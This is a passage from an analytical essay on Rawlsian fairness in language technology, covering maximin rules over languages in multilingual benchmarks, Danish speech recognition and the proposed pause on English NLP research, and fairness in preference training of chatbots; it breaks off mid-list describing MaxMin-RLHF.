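A model trained on Turkish scores lowest on Swahili, at 69.3. Training on Swahili instead raises the Swahili score to 71.4, and the lowest score is then 69.5, for Urdu. Maximin therefore favors training on Swahili by 0.2 points, even though 13 of the 15 languages score lower than they did with Turkish, including Urdu, which falls from 70.3. This is because maximin compares the lowest scores regardless of which language has them.

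A margin of 0.2 is too small to show that Swahili is a better training language than Turkish. Developers normally train on English, but training on Swahili gives a floor 3.2 points higher and an average 0.3 points higher, so a developer could have helped the worst-served languages without lowering the average. Training on a badly served language doesn't always work, however. Training on Urdu lowered the average to 71.5, and even Urdu scored lower than it did after training on Turkish.

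### Where maximin comes from

Choudhury and Deshpande don't simply assume maximin. They take over a proof from economics, which starts from Pareto efficiency and what they call the least difference principle. The principle compares two models, A and B, that differ in only two languages, x and y. It prefers B if

A's score in x < B's score in x < B's score in y < A's score in y

B is better if the worse-served language gains, the better-served one loses, and the two stay in the same order. The sizes of the gain and the loss make no difference.

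An example shows how this leads to maximin. Suppose model A scores 50 and 90 in two languages, model B scores 52 in both, and a third model, C, scores 51 and 51.5. The least difference principle ranks C above A, because C raises the lower score and reduces the higher one without taking it below the other. Pareto efficiency ranks B above C, because B scores higher in both languages. So B ranks above A, even though choosing B lowers the score in one language by 38 points and raises it in the other by only two. The same steps work whenever B's lowest score is higher than A's.

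The proof also requires that the ranking stay the same when two languages swap scores and when every score is rescaled in the same way. Ranking by the average fails the second condition. Scores of 36 and 100 have a higher average than 65 and 65, but if a benchmark reported the square roots of these numbers, the second pair would have the higher average. The lowest score stays the lowest on any such scale. This is a fair point against the average, since the scale of a benchmark is partly a matter of convention. But the proof depends mainly on the least difference principle, and anyone who thinks a 38-point loss outweighs a two-point gain will reject that principle.

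Choudhury and Deshpande misread Rawls when they attribute the principle to him and say he wants to narrow the gap between unequal accuracies. Economists call this condition Hammond equity, after Peter Hammond, who published on it in 1976. Rawls accepts a larger gap if it improves the worst-off position, as when his principle selects economy C over perfect equality in the table of four economies.

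For language models, suppose one scores 50 and 60 and another scores 51 and 95. The gap grows from 10 points to 44, and Rawls's principle still favours the second model because its floor is higher. So does the proof, since the second model wins by Pareto efficiency. The mistake is therefore in the description and leaves the maximin rule intact, but a developer who took the description literally would choose the first model. (An argument that gaps really do matter more than floors comes up with Danish speech recognition.)

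A second result connects maximin to the average. Suppose a company doesn't know which languages its customers will use most, and wants a model that does well under the least favourable weights. For any model, these fall entirely on its worst language, so the weighted average equals the floor. A cautious utilitarian who prepares for this case will therefore choose by maximin.

Choudhury and Deshpande also show that, if the company can mix models at random, a single set of language weights, fixed before anyone picks a model, gives the same value as maximizing the lowest score. Suppose A scores 80 and 40 in two languages, and B scores 50 and 60. If the company uses A for a random fifth of requests and B for the rest, both languages average 56, which is the highest the lowest score can be. With a weight of 0.4 on the first language and 0.6 on the second, A's weighted average is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6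 × 40 = 56, and B's is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 = 56. Every mixture of the two therefore also has a weighted average of 56.

How much this matters depends on how uncertain the weights are. On TyDiQA, if the other eight languages share the remaining weight equally, MMTE overtakes XLM-R only when Korean has more than 36 per cent of the total, compared with 11 per cent under equal weighting. Choudhury and Deshpande accept that a developer may rule out implausible weights, but if the developer rules out giving Korean that much, caution is no longer a reason to choose MMTE. The result also doesn't support Rawls's own argument for the difference principle, which did not rest on caution.

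### Faulty tests and ties

Maximin compares scores between languages, but those scores may not be comparable. XTREME warns of this for four of its tests, including TyDiQA, in which each language has its own test material. The four include all three tests on which maximin selects MMTE over XLM-R. If the Korean questions are harder than the rest, both models will score lower in Korean. As long as they lose about the same number of points, the difference between their averages will stay about the same. The floor is more sensitive, because a single hard test can make a language the lowest-scoring one. Without Korean, the floor would be 64.0 for XLM-R and 53.9 for MMTE, so maximin would select XLM-R instead.

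The third of these tests, finding names of people, places and organisations in a text, is a worse case. All four models score below 4 out of 100 in Thai. MMTE's 3.9 is the highest, so MMTE wins under maximin, although it has the lowest average of the four. Without Thai, mBERT wins by 29.0 to 28.9. A computer generated the labels for this test, and when every model scores close to zero, the labels may well be wrong.

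Choudhury and Deshpande recommend looking closely at languages with unusual scores before applying any rule, and leaving a language out if its test set is unreliable. This is sensible but easy to abuse, because a very low score can come from a bad test set or from a model that works badly in that language, which is what a Rawlsian worries about. Someone who reads Thai should check a sample of the labels before anyone drops Thai.

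Ties are a more common problem. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, compared entries to a 2021 contest for search systems by each system's score on its worst query, and 83 per cent of the entries tied. Most systems fail completely on at least one query, so their minimum score is zero.

*XTREME-R* (2021) has six sets of simple questions in 50 languages, such as who is smaller if Don is smaller than William. On each set, XLM-R and mBERT both get every question wrong in at least one language, so maximin can't separate them either. Yet on the questions about comparisons, XLM-R's average error rate is 47.3 per cent and mBERT's is 95.8 per cent.

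Leximin chooses XLM-R over mBERT. On the comparison questions, XLM-R gets every answer wrong in eight languages and mBERT does so in 19. Their eight lowest scores are therefore tied at zero, and XLM-R wins on the ninth-lowest, with 0.5 per cent of answers right against mBERT's zero. That is a very small margin for a decision about 50 languages, though the average also favours XLM-R. XLM-R is still worse for speakers of Wolof, because it gets every comparison question wrong in their language, while mBERT gets about 40 per cent right.

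Diaz points out that plain maximin also violates the Pareto principle. If two systems score 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 1, 0.8, 0.1, the first is clearly better, but maximin ranks them equally because both have a minimum of 0.1. Leximin ranks the first higher. Since Choudhury and Deshpande derive their rule partly from Pareto efficiency, leximin fits their argument better than maximin, and they recommend it when the minimum scores tie. But leximin doesn't correct for faulty tests, and Diaz notes that the usual statistics for averages don't apply to a rule based on a single worst score.

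### Languages or speakers

On TyDiQA, maximin over languages picks MMTE, which scores higher than XLM-R on Korean but lower on Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, among others. South Koreans are on average far better off than speakers of those three languages, so XLM-R is probably the better choice by Rawls's definition of the least advantaged.

Choudhury and Deshpande treat a language as an entity in its own right, with its own grammar, vocabulary and resources, and they defend this on practical grounds. If speakers were the recipients instead, researchers would have to measure how useful a system is to them, which existing benchmarks don't do. For some languages, a predictive keyboard might be much more useful than a part-of-speech tagger. This difficulty explains why researchers compare languages, but it doesn't show that a language can have a claim of justice, since the parties in Rawls's original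 position represent citizens.

Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, bring speakers back in. They studied the 22 languages that India officially recognises, plus English. Their first measure is a weighted average, in which performance counts as a fraction of the best possible score and

weight of a language = (its speakers)^τ ÷ the sum of (speakers)^τ over all languages

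The exponent τ (tau) sets how much a language's number of speakers affects its weight. At τ = 0, each of the 23 languages gets 4.3 per cent of the weight. At τ = 1, which Khanuja and colleagues prefer, Hindi, with 692 million speakers, gets about 44 per cent, and Bodo, with 1.6 million, gets 0.1 per cent. *UniMax* (2023), which presents a method for balancing languages in training data, also expresses doubt that a language is the right unit and suggests exploring a similar alternative.

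Weighting languages by their number of speakers treats people equally, but a model could then fail entirely in Bodo and its score would barely drop. Maximin over languages has the opposite fault, since the needs of 1.6 million Bodo speakers can override everyone else's. Rawls largely avoids this problem because his least advantaged are a broad social class. One could follow him by starting with the poorest people and asking which languages they use. Khanuja and colleagues report that nearly 22 per cent of Indians live below the poverty line, and a measure based on that group might be quite different from either of the other two.

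Their second measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all languages have the same score and approaches 1 if only one language scores above zero. The best models had a coefficient of about 0.76, higher than estimates for world income. But Khanuja and colleagues gave a score of zero to every language without a test set. For the task of comparing two sentences, they had tests in only three of the 23 languages. A model that did equally well in all three would still have a coefficient of 1 − 3/23, or 0.87, and the reported values are 0.87 and 0.88. Among tested languages only, the average coefficient was between 0.04 and 0.10.

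So the high figure mostly reflects missing tests. The lack of tests is a serious inequality, but maximin can't detect it because a language without a test has no score to compare. The Gini coefficient has a different weakness from a Rawlsian point of view, since it is 0 whenever a model serves every language equally, even if it serves them all badly.

Khanuja and colleagues also trained XLM-R to find names, using 1,000 labelled examples divided evenly among seven languages. It scored 65.4 on the speaker-weighted measure, compared with 59.0 after training on 10,000 examples in English. The Gini coefficient fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. A developer who can still collect data may therefore not have to choose between raising the average and reducing inequality.

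Some speakers may not want technology in their first language. Mukhija, Choudhury and Bali (2021), in *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good*, endorse giving priority to the most marginalised communities as one option, but warn that a speaker of a minority language may prefer the majority language because it offers better opportunities, and that pushing the minority language on them would be "overreaching". They suggest asking people what they would pay for different tools. This measure is awkward for a Rawlsian because poor people can't offer much for any tool.

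The political theorists Brian Carey and Andrew Shorten, in work for the European research project MIME, ask what it means for a person to be linguistically disadvantaged. Their answer starts from the fit between someone's language skills and the languages that people speak and value in the society around them. They compare four ways to measure it:

- how many people someone can communicate with
- how many of their preferences go unmet for linguistic reasons
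- which resources they can obtain, such as public services and income
- what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy

The first can mislead because a person may live well among few speakers, and the second because people lower their expectations. The third is closest to Rawls. Carey and Shorten prefer the fourth, the capability approach that Lundgard recommended for autocomplete. On any of them, a poor model score in someone's first language is at most weak evidence of disadvantage. A Finnish speaker with good English may barely notice it, but a migrant who depends on translation to see a doctor could be badly affected.

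Their example of the European Union's 24 official languages shows how this changes a decision. A utilitarian would drop some of them if the savings outweighed the burden on people who then had to learn another language. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would object to dropping a language of any size if its speakers were among the less advantaged Europeans, because money can't make up for some of the symbolic and democratic losses.

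A single score per language also hides differences in how well a model works for different speakers of that language. *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair across Languages?* (Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard, 2022) tested three models on fill-in-the-blank sentences from people of different genders and native languages. The models worked almost equally well for these groups in Spanish but very unequally in German, so anyone choosing a model by its average German score would overlook the disparity.

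### How recent evaluations report the gaps

The models in these examples are long out of date, but *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) reports that large language models still understand some languages better than others. Choudhury and Deshpande recommended rankings based on several principles of fairness in 2021. Yet Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that many benchmarks still published only an average across languages, which doesn't show the lowest score or the gap between languages.

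Hu and colleagues propose a measure of the gap. They estimate what a typical model would score on a given test in a given language, then divide a model's actual score by that estimate. A model that scores 60 where 50 is typical gets a ratio of 1.2. The more the ratio varies between languages, relative to its average, the less fair the model is. When applied to published results for 13 models and variants, the measure showed that GPT-4 performed better overall than the much older mBERT but less evenly across languages. Within OpenAI's own series, newer models were both better and more even.

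The method also corrects for differences in which tests cover each language. Haitian Creole appeared in only one of the 11 test sets, an easy one, so it ranked among the ten best-served languages by raw average. After the correction, it ranked 34th. A developer using raw averages to find the worst-served languages would have overlooked it.

This standard of fairness is weaker than Rawls's. If models typically score 30 in a language because there is little text to learn from, a model that scores 30 counts as serving that language fully. Hu and colleagues chose this standard because equal scores are hard to achieve with such unequal data. But the lack of data may result from unequal opportunities, and a Rawlsian would want to know the model's actual score as well as its ratio to the typical score.

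*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), a study of translated speeches from the European Parliament, ranks source languages instead of averaging their quality scores, because the scores are not comparable between language pairs. For each target language, the worst-translated source language gets 0 points and the best gets 19, so a perfectly fair model would give every language an average of 9.5. English ranked best overall and Lithuanian worst, and Lithuanian almost always ranked last with one model, Qwen3-8B. By raw scores, the worst-translated language would have been Estonian.

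Ranks don't show how large a gap is, and the underlying scores suggest it can be considerable. For translation into Bulgarian, the study reports scores of 37.0 from English and 20.2 from Greek on a scale that measures overlap with a human translation. Publishing each language's score, number of test items and number of speakers would let readers apply whichever rule they think is right.

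## Danish speech recognition and the proposal to pause English research

A single score for Danish can't show how well a system works for different groups of Danes. In 2022, the best publicly available Danish speech recogniser came from a multinational technology company, which built it ahead of a product launch in Denmark. The company expected its customers to be young and urban, so it recorded people aged 20 to 30 in the largest cities. In an article published online that year, A. K. Jørgensen and Anders Søgaard reported that the recogniser worked well for young city dwellers and terribly for other people.

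They did not name the company or publish error rates for each group. The only figure they gave was anecdotal. With the models then available, they had seen error rates up to 900 per cent higher for non-native speakers of a dialect than for a product's target group. An increase of 900 per cent means ten times as many errors, so a recogniser that got one word in twenty wrong for its target group would get half the words wrong for these speakers.

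Jørgensen and Søgaard blamed a way of thinking about fairness that they traced to Rawls. They accepted accuracy as the thing to distribute, unlike Lundgard, and objected to the difference principle as the rule for distributing it. They wanted a rule of equality instead. Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, then suggested some drastic remedies. (NLP stands for natural language processing, the research field behind language technologies.)

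### Building for early adopters and testing on current users

Jørgensen and Søgaard call the Danish company's approach subgroup test ballooning. A developer first tailors a product to likely early adopters, because they give fast feedback, and later extends it to others. Developers argue that cheap experiments in English and frequent feedback from young users speed up progress for everyone. Jørgensen and Søgaard reply that there is little evidence for this. Other groups speak differently and want different things, so adapting a product for them usually takes a lot of extra work, and smaller markets offer less revenue to pay for it. Amazon launched its voice assistant Alexa in 2014, and eight years later it was available in only eight languages.

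They also object to snapshot-representative evaluation, testing a product on a representative sample of its current users. Those users are mostly people the product already suits. Suppose that four-fifths of a recogniser's users are young, with an error rate of 5 per cent, and the rest are older, with an error rate of 30 per cent. The average is 10 per cent. If half of the country's adults are older, the average for the country would be 17.5 per cent, but the company would still report 10 per cent.

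This is a good objection to averages, but it is weaker against the difference principle, because the worst group's error rate is 30 per cent in either sample. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) develops a test along these lines and cites Rawls as its basis. The developer chooses some attributes, such as age and region, and a minimum group size. The method then estimates the average loss for the worst-served subpopulation of at least that size.

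In the example, the worst-served fifth of users has an error rate of 30 per cent. The worst-served half consists of all the older users and some of the young ones, and its error rate is

(0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.5 = 15 per cent

If the company accepts an error rate of at most 15 per cent, it can guarantee acceptable performance only for groups that make up at least half of its users. The average of 10 per cent does not show how weak this guarantee is. The method can also find badly served groups that combine several traits, such as older people outside the cities, even if nobody has named them in advance. In data on doses of a blood thinner, Li and colleagues found that errors varied significantly between combinations of age and race.

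No such test can detect people who are missing from the data. If older Danes have given up on the recogniser, there are no recordings of them to score. Jørgensen and Søgaard have a point here against Rawlsian practice, but it applies equally to their own rule, because a recogniser used only by young people could pass a test of equal accuracy for all its users.

### Whether the field had adopted Rawls

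Jørgensen and Søgaard claim that AI researchers and developers have "uniformly" adopted a Rawlsian definition of fairness, by which they mean maximising performance for the worst-served group. The five papers they cite don't support the claim.

Li and colleagues adopt the difference principle, but they contrast their approach with a large literature that tries to equalise performance between groups. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, define Rawlsian fairness as maximising the welfare of the worst-off group, and treat it as one of several qualities that leaderboards, which rank models by test scores, fail to reward. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, mentions the veil of ignorance in a list of procedures for deriving ethical rules, and takes a principle of justice from American research ethics. A study of gender bias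 inside the language model GPT-2 cites Rawls for the view that models must not treat people differently because of their attributes, which is a ban on discrimination rather than the difference principle.

The last of the five is the study of court cases by Chalkidis and colleagues, including Søgaard. They trace fairness in machine learning to Rawls's idea of equal opportunity, then define a fair model as one that performs similarly for all groups. Jørgensen and Søgaard recommend this same standard as an alternative to Rawls. Søgaard later softened the claim to "almost uniformly", citing the same papers.

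Some researchers use Rawls as Jørgensen and Søgaard describe, including Hashimoto and colleagues in work on autocomplete and Choudhury and Deshpande in work on multilingual models. But much of the field wasn't applying any theory of fairness. Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022), in *Square One Bias in NLP*, classified recent papers by hand and found that the typical experiment trained a model on English data and optimised it for accuracy alone. Most papers on multilingual models also considered only accuracy, while most papers on fairness were limited to English.

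Companies that build for early adopters therefore probably did not get the idea from Rawls. Søgaard lists five other justifications for favouring English speakers and the tech-savvy, which he adapted from a study of how people defend unequal incomes. He has heard all five in conversation, but nobody has measured how common each is.

| Justification | Example | Søgaard's response |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | English data are abundant | At least the hundred biggest languages have plenty of text |
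| Desert | Early users invest time in testing | They tend to be young, urban and well educated, so rewarding them creates a vicious circle |
| Procedure | Firms and laboratories decide for themselves what to work on | Ethics guidelines already limit what researchers may do |
| Reference | Other products also reach English-speaking markets first | The same excuse is always available |
| Need | Dyslexic readers require simplified text | This can justify unequal treatment |

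Of these justifications, only the appeal to need concerns how the worst-served people will fare, so a Rawlsian can't accept the others as they stand either. Someone who thinks firms may work on whatever they like is unlikely to act differently because researchers have changed their definition of fairness.

### The promise of later benefit

The argument that Jørgensen and Søgaard call a loophole depends mainly on when the benefits arrive. A company can admit that its speech recogniser fails older Danes today, but say that quick progress with young users will give older Danes a better product later. Because Rawls allows inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, the company appears to have met his condition. Søgaard compares this with the argument that tax cuts for high earners eventually help the poor, and asks what happens if they don't.

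Under the difference principle, the inequality is unjust if older Danes don't benefit from it. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls starts from an imaginary equal division and asks whether people in each social position could reasonably prefer their prospects with the inequality to their prospects without it. He does not let one group's larger gains make up for another group's losses. The full principle is stricter. It would require the company to show that older Danes can expect more from a recogniser built first for the young than from one built with recordings of all ages.

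Jørgensen and Søgaard say there is little evidence of such a benefit. If they are right, early-adopter development fails Rawls's test. Their dispute with the developers is about facts, since both sides could accept the difference principle and still disagree about what will happen to Danish speech recognition over the next ten years.

The loophole is more serious when the principle has to be enforced. Rawls's first wording of the principle allows inequalities that are "reasonably expected" to be to everyone's advantage, and a company can always produce an optimistic forecast. Anyone with a suitable test set can check on the day of release whether a recogniser is equally accurate for old and young, but a promise about later versions takes years to check. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to verify that their institutions are just, so this difficulty counts against using his principle to regulate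 products, even if the principle is correct.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require developers to report a model's performance on the worst-off group, which would give developers a reason to improve it. The reports would also create a record, so if a company promised in 2022 that its recogniser would soon work for older speakers, anyone could look up the error rate for that group in 2024.

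The promise could also be kept for older speakers as a group without helping most of the people who are old today. Rawls compares what people can expect over a complete life, and a Dane who is 80 now is unlikely to benefit from a recogniser that will understand 80-year-olds in fifteen years.

### Søgaard's simulation

Søgaard used a small simulation to show how such a promise can fail. An imaginary company starts with 50 users from a group that is quick to adopt new products and five from another group. It uses its users' data to train a decision tree, a simple model that sorts each case into one of two classes after at most four questions. Up to 20 new users join at each step, and each group grows in proportion to how well the model performs on it. Søgaard ran the simulation on four randomly generated datasets, and the gap in accuracy between the groups widened over time.

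The result involves no speech and no real users, and it depends heavily on what "in proportion" means. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time for the majority and 60 per cent for the minority. If 20 newcomers divide in the ratio 90 to 60, eight come from the minority, and its share of all users rises from 9 to 17 per cent. But if growth also depends on the size of each group, as it would if users recruited their friends, only about one of the 20 comes from the minority, and its share falls to about 8 per cent. The minority fades from the data only in the second case, and whether that case fits voice assistants depends on how people come to use them.

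Søgaard concludes that the company is wrong to expect accuracy for the minority to catch up. Even if that is right, a gap can widen while both groups' results improve, and the difference principle requires only that the minority do as well as it can. To show that starting with early adopters harms the minority in Rawls's sense, the simulation would need to compare this company with one that starts with equal numbers from each group and then grows in the same way.

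### Three arguments about relative position

Rawls is mainly concerned with the absolute position of the least advantaged, or how much they have. Jørgensen and Søgaard think that for language technology, the relative position of the least advantaged, or how far they are behind others, can matter more. They give three reasons.

Hashimoto and colleagues modelled a loop for autocomplete in which badly served users leave and the next version serves their group worse. Jørgensen and Søgaard add that the gains from tolerating inequality don't last, because absolute performance rises so quickly. When researchers launched SuperGLUE, a test of English comprehension, in May 2019, people scored well above the best model, but by January 2021 a model had overtaken them. A group that has stopped using a product may never benefit from such progress. In Hashimoto and colleagues' equations, people stay or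 leave according to their own group's losses, whatever happens to others. If users behave this way, improving the product for the worst-served group is what keeps its members using it.

Another reason is that unequal performance is often a sign of a poor model. For example, young film reviewers might use "fast-paced" mostly as praise. A model that treats the word as praise will do well on their reviews and badly on those of older people who use it differently. Forcing the model to do equally well for both groups makes it rely on words such as "good" and "bad", which mean the same to everyone, so it should cope better with new kinds of users. This is plausible, but a model can also be equally bad for everyone, and on the Swiss court cases, narrower gaps between groups came with a lower score for the worst-served group.

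The remaining argument is that early adopters write the first reviews, so their experience shapes what later users expect, and people for whom the product works badly are then disappointed and lose trust in it. Jørgensen and Søgaard cite research on voice assistants in which some of the worse-served groups were also especially sensitive to unmet expectations. Of the three arguments, this one depends most directly on the gap in performance, because the same error rate would disappoint people less if nobody had told them to expect better. However, more honest advertising might solve part of the problem.

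In all three arguments, the objection to a large gap today is that it will leave some people with a worse product, or none, in the future. A Rawlsian can agree with all three and conclude that developers should keep gaps small to protect the worst-served users in the long run. To reject Rawls's principle, Jørgensen and Søgaard would need to argue that a gap is wrong even when closing it helps nobody.

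### Rawls's own limits on inequality

Jørgensen and Søgaard quote Rawls's requirement of fair equality of opportunity but concentrate on the difference principle. The requirement gives another reason to object to large gaps. Suppose a hospital requires its staff to dictate their notes, and the speech recogniser constantly mistranscribes people who grew up speaking a rural dialect. Two equally able and hard-working nurses then have unequal prospects because of where they grew up. Rawls gives fair opportunity priority over the difference principle, so the hospital couldn't defend this by promising that dialect speakers will gain from a better product later.

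The social bases of self-respect are also among Rawls's primary goods. The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages* argues that even basic tools such as keyboards and spell checkers raise the value of a language, which can affect its speakers' self-esteem and education. If a large gap in performance makes older people or dialect speakers feel that they don't count, it leaves them worse off by Rawls's own measure, even if the recogniser works slightly better for them than before. The extent of the harm depends on what the software is for. A public telephone service that recognises only some citizens' speech is closer to what Rawls had in mind than a dictation app, which users can delete if it fails.

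### Nielsen's principle and levelling down

Jørgensen and Søgaard take their alternative from the philosopher Kai Nielsen. In the version they quote, society first provides for shared needs, maintains its productive capacity and allows for people's differing needs and preferences. Each person then has a right to an equal share of income and wealth. Jørgensen and Søgaard apply this to AI by requiring equal, or nearly equal, performance for all important groups. In their story about Martians who want to adopt human technology, the Martian president makes a temporary exception so that new tools will work better for dyslexics than for others. This fits Nielsen's allowance for differing needs.

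The standard objection to equality is that one can achieve it by making people worse off. Suppose one recogniser has an error rate of 5 per cent for young people and 12 per cent for older people, and another has 15 per cent for both. A rule of equal accuracy selects the second, although it is worse for everyone, while the difference principle selects the first. Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection in *Equality or priority* (1991). He directed it at the view that inequality is bad in itself, which implies that a world where everyone is equally badly off is better in at least one respect than an unequal one. Parfit distinguished this from the view that inequality is unjust, and Jørgensen and Søgaard seem closer to the latter, since they complain about what companies do. Even so, a rule that required the company to release the 15 per cent model would be hard to defend to older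 Danes.

An egalitarian can accept that levelling down improves one thing, equality, and still call it worse overall because people's welfare matters too. The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection and need not give up their view because of it. Some training methods combine the two concerns in a formula. One that Chalkidis and colleagues tested, called V-REx, minimises

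average loss + λ × variance of the groups' losses

The variance measures how far the groups' losses are from each other, and the developer chooses λ (lambda) to set the importance of equality. Suppose two equally large groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 under one model and 0.7 each under another. The averages are 0.4 and 0.7, and the variances are 0.04 and 0. The formula ranks the first model higher if λ is below 7.5. If λ is above 7.5, it ranks the second higher for the sake of equality, even though both groups are worse off under that model. A developer who uses this method has to decide how much of this levelling down to accept.

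Nielsen (1990), in *Liberal and Socialist Egalitarianism*, rejected levelling down to "a Spartan world where we share out the misery equally". He intended his principle of equality for conditions of abundance, with the whole world as productive as Switzerland then was. Until the world reached that point, he regarded equality as an ideal to approach gradually. He conceded that it was a mistake to demand precisely equal shares. Because people's needs differ, he thought society should aim to satisfy them equally, with roughly equal resources as a means to that and a way to stop some people from dominating others. By then he saw less difference between his theory of justice and Rawls's than he once had, and he called their disagreement a family quarrel.

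These revisions make Nielsen a poor source for a strict rule of equal accuracy. Danish speech recognition was far from abundant in 2022, and equal error rates would not satisfy people's needs equally if some of them depend on dictation and others can type. His worry about domination also has little to do with most software, although people whose voices fill the training data influence what everyone else gets. Nielsen thought that equality required workers to own and control the means of production, so taking only his rule for sharing is as selective as taking only the difference principle from Rawls.

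Jørgensen and Søgaard's Martian story contains a possible answer. When other Martians complain that early adopters will have to wait for everyone else to catch up, the visitor who proposed the policy replies that it allows any new technology that works equally well for everyone. A company under such a rule could sell its recogniser sooner by improving it for older speakers, and would gain little by making it worse for young ones. Young users would still go without a useful product in the meantime. Whether the delay is justified depends on how long it lasts and whether older speakers get a better recogniser as a result, and a Rawlsian would ask both questions.

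### Quotas, a tax or a ban

Søgaard extended the argument from groups of Danes to languages. Estimates available in 2022 put the share of research at leading conferences that was on English at between 50 and 90 per cent, averaging about two thirds, and he saw no improvement over the previous ten years. He attributes this mainly to prestige, as leaderboards often rank systems by their results in English, and papers on other languages are cited less. A shortage of data is a weaker excuse, because GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, and he estimates that at least the hundred biggest languages have that much.

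He proposed three measures, modelled on climate policy, for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the field's main conferences:

- Quotas: the ACL would limit the number of English models, or of studies with unrepresentative users or annotators, and laboratories could sell any allowance they didn't need.
- A tax: researchers who work on English would pay higher conference fees, lose points in peer review or become ineligible for awards.
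- A ban: for one year, conferences would automatically reject papers on English or with unrepresentative users or annotators.

Søgaard thought the ban would be the least intrusive and bureaucratic of the three, and compared it to car-free Sundays. The ACL's 2022 conference accepted 702 papers, and he argued that the same number on other languages would be a big step forward. He expected researchers to adapt quickly. He admitted that some would cheat by machine-translating English data, and that a ban might hurt students, who have less time to change direction than their professors. He left the choice of measures to the research community.

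From a Rawlsian point of view, the ban has the wrong target. A laboratory could comply by moving from English to German, which would do nothing for the least advantaged speakers. A ban on English also wouldn't have affected the Danish recogniser. The rule against unrepresentative users would have applied to it only if the company had wanted to publish a paper.

The case for a pause also depends on whether English research helps speakers of other languages. If it does, a pause could level down by slowing progress for everyone. In *Should we Stop Training More Monolingual Models, and Simply Use Machine Translation*, Isbister, Carlsson and Sahlgren (2021) argued that it does. English models were improving fast, and this improved machine translation, so they thought translating texts from low-resource languages into English was more effective than building separate models for those languages.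 This approach works only where the translation is good. It also doesn't solve the Danish problem, because a system has to recognise speech before it can translate it.

More recent results don't settle the matter. Hu and colleagues found that OpenAI's models are performing more evenly across languages, as developers had promised, but those models learn from text in many languages, so the improvement may owe little to research on English. In speech recognition, the large gain for Cantonese came from work aimed at the worst-served languages rather than from progress in English. That suggests a more modest policy than a ban, in which conferences could reserve part of their programme for the languages and speakers with the worst results and let English researchers compete for the rest.

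## Training chatbots on conflicting preferences

Danes of all ages want a speech recogniser to write down what they said, but chatbot users often want different answers to the same question. One person wants two sentences and another wants a full explanation, and on politics or religion they may want opposite things. Researchers who apply a maximin rule to chatbots therefore usually define the worst-served group as the one whose preferences the chatbot satisfies least. This definition differs greatly from Rawls's approach, because he did not think justice was a matter of satisfying preferences.

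### How one reward model averages over groups

Developers shape a chatbot's answers by preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a language model on example answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, so that

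chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

In the third step, the developers adjust the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have moved from those of the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drift. The penalty discourages strange answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model.

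Each answer gets a single score, even when annotators disagree. Suppose 90 per cent of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one 30 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent prefer the short answer 90 per cent of the time. The pooled rate for the short answer is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the long answer gets the higher score. The third step can then enlarge the majority's advantage. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the trained chatbot gives the long one 64 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 99.7 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call this narrowing preference collapse.

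They also explain that a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom to score each answer ranks answers by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. This is a form of the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, and it can help a large minority. If 55 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 per cent rank them B, C, A, then B wins, since nobody puts it last. If the split is 90 to 10, A wins, although the minority puts it last.

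Maximin would protect the small minority too. Suppose a developer can choose between two policies, or ways of answering, and knows how well each one satisfies each group on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.69 |

P has the higher weighted average, but Q is better under maximin. Q would have the higher average only if the minority made up more than a third of users.

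Real developers don't have such a table. A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical comparisons even though their average satisfaction with the answers differs. Ordinary preference training therefore can't be relied on to maximise average satisfaction, let alone the satisfaction of the worst-served group.

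### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on how badly a single reward model fits a group:

mismatch ≥ ε × (1 − the group's share of annotators) / 4D

Here D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer, and ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are. With only two groups, ε is the difference between their preferences, which is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in the example of short and long answers. For the minority, ε × (1 − share) is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is the distance between its own rate of 0.9 and the pooled rate of 0.36. For the majority, it is 0.06. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't reduce the mismatch, because it comes from pooling them.

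A second theorem extends this to the finished chatbot. It compares the reward a group gets with what it would get from a chatbot trained for that group alone, and shows that the shortfall is at least a certain size, which is larger for small and distinctive groups. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. It is a good argument against using one reward model, but no single chatbot, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, could match separately trained chatbots for two groups that want opposite answers.

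Their method needs a reward model for each group, and developers often don't know who belongs to which group. The developer therefore picks a number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
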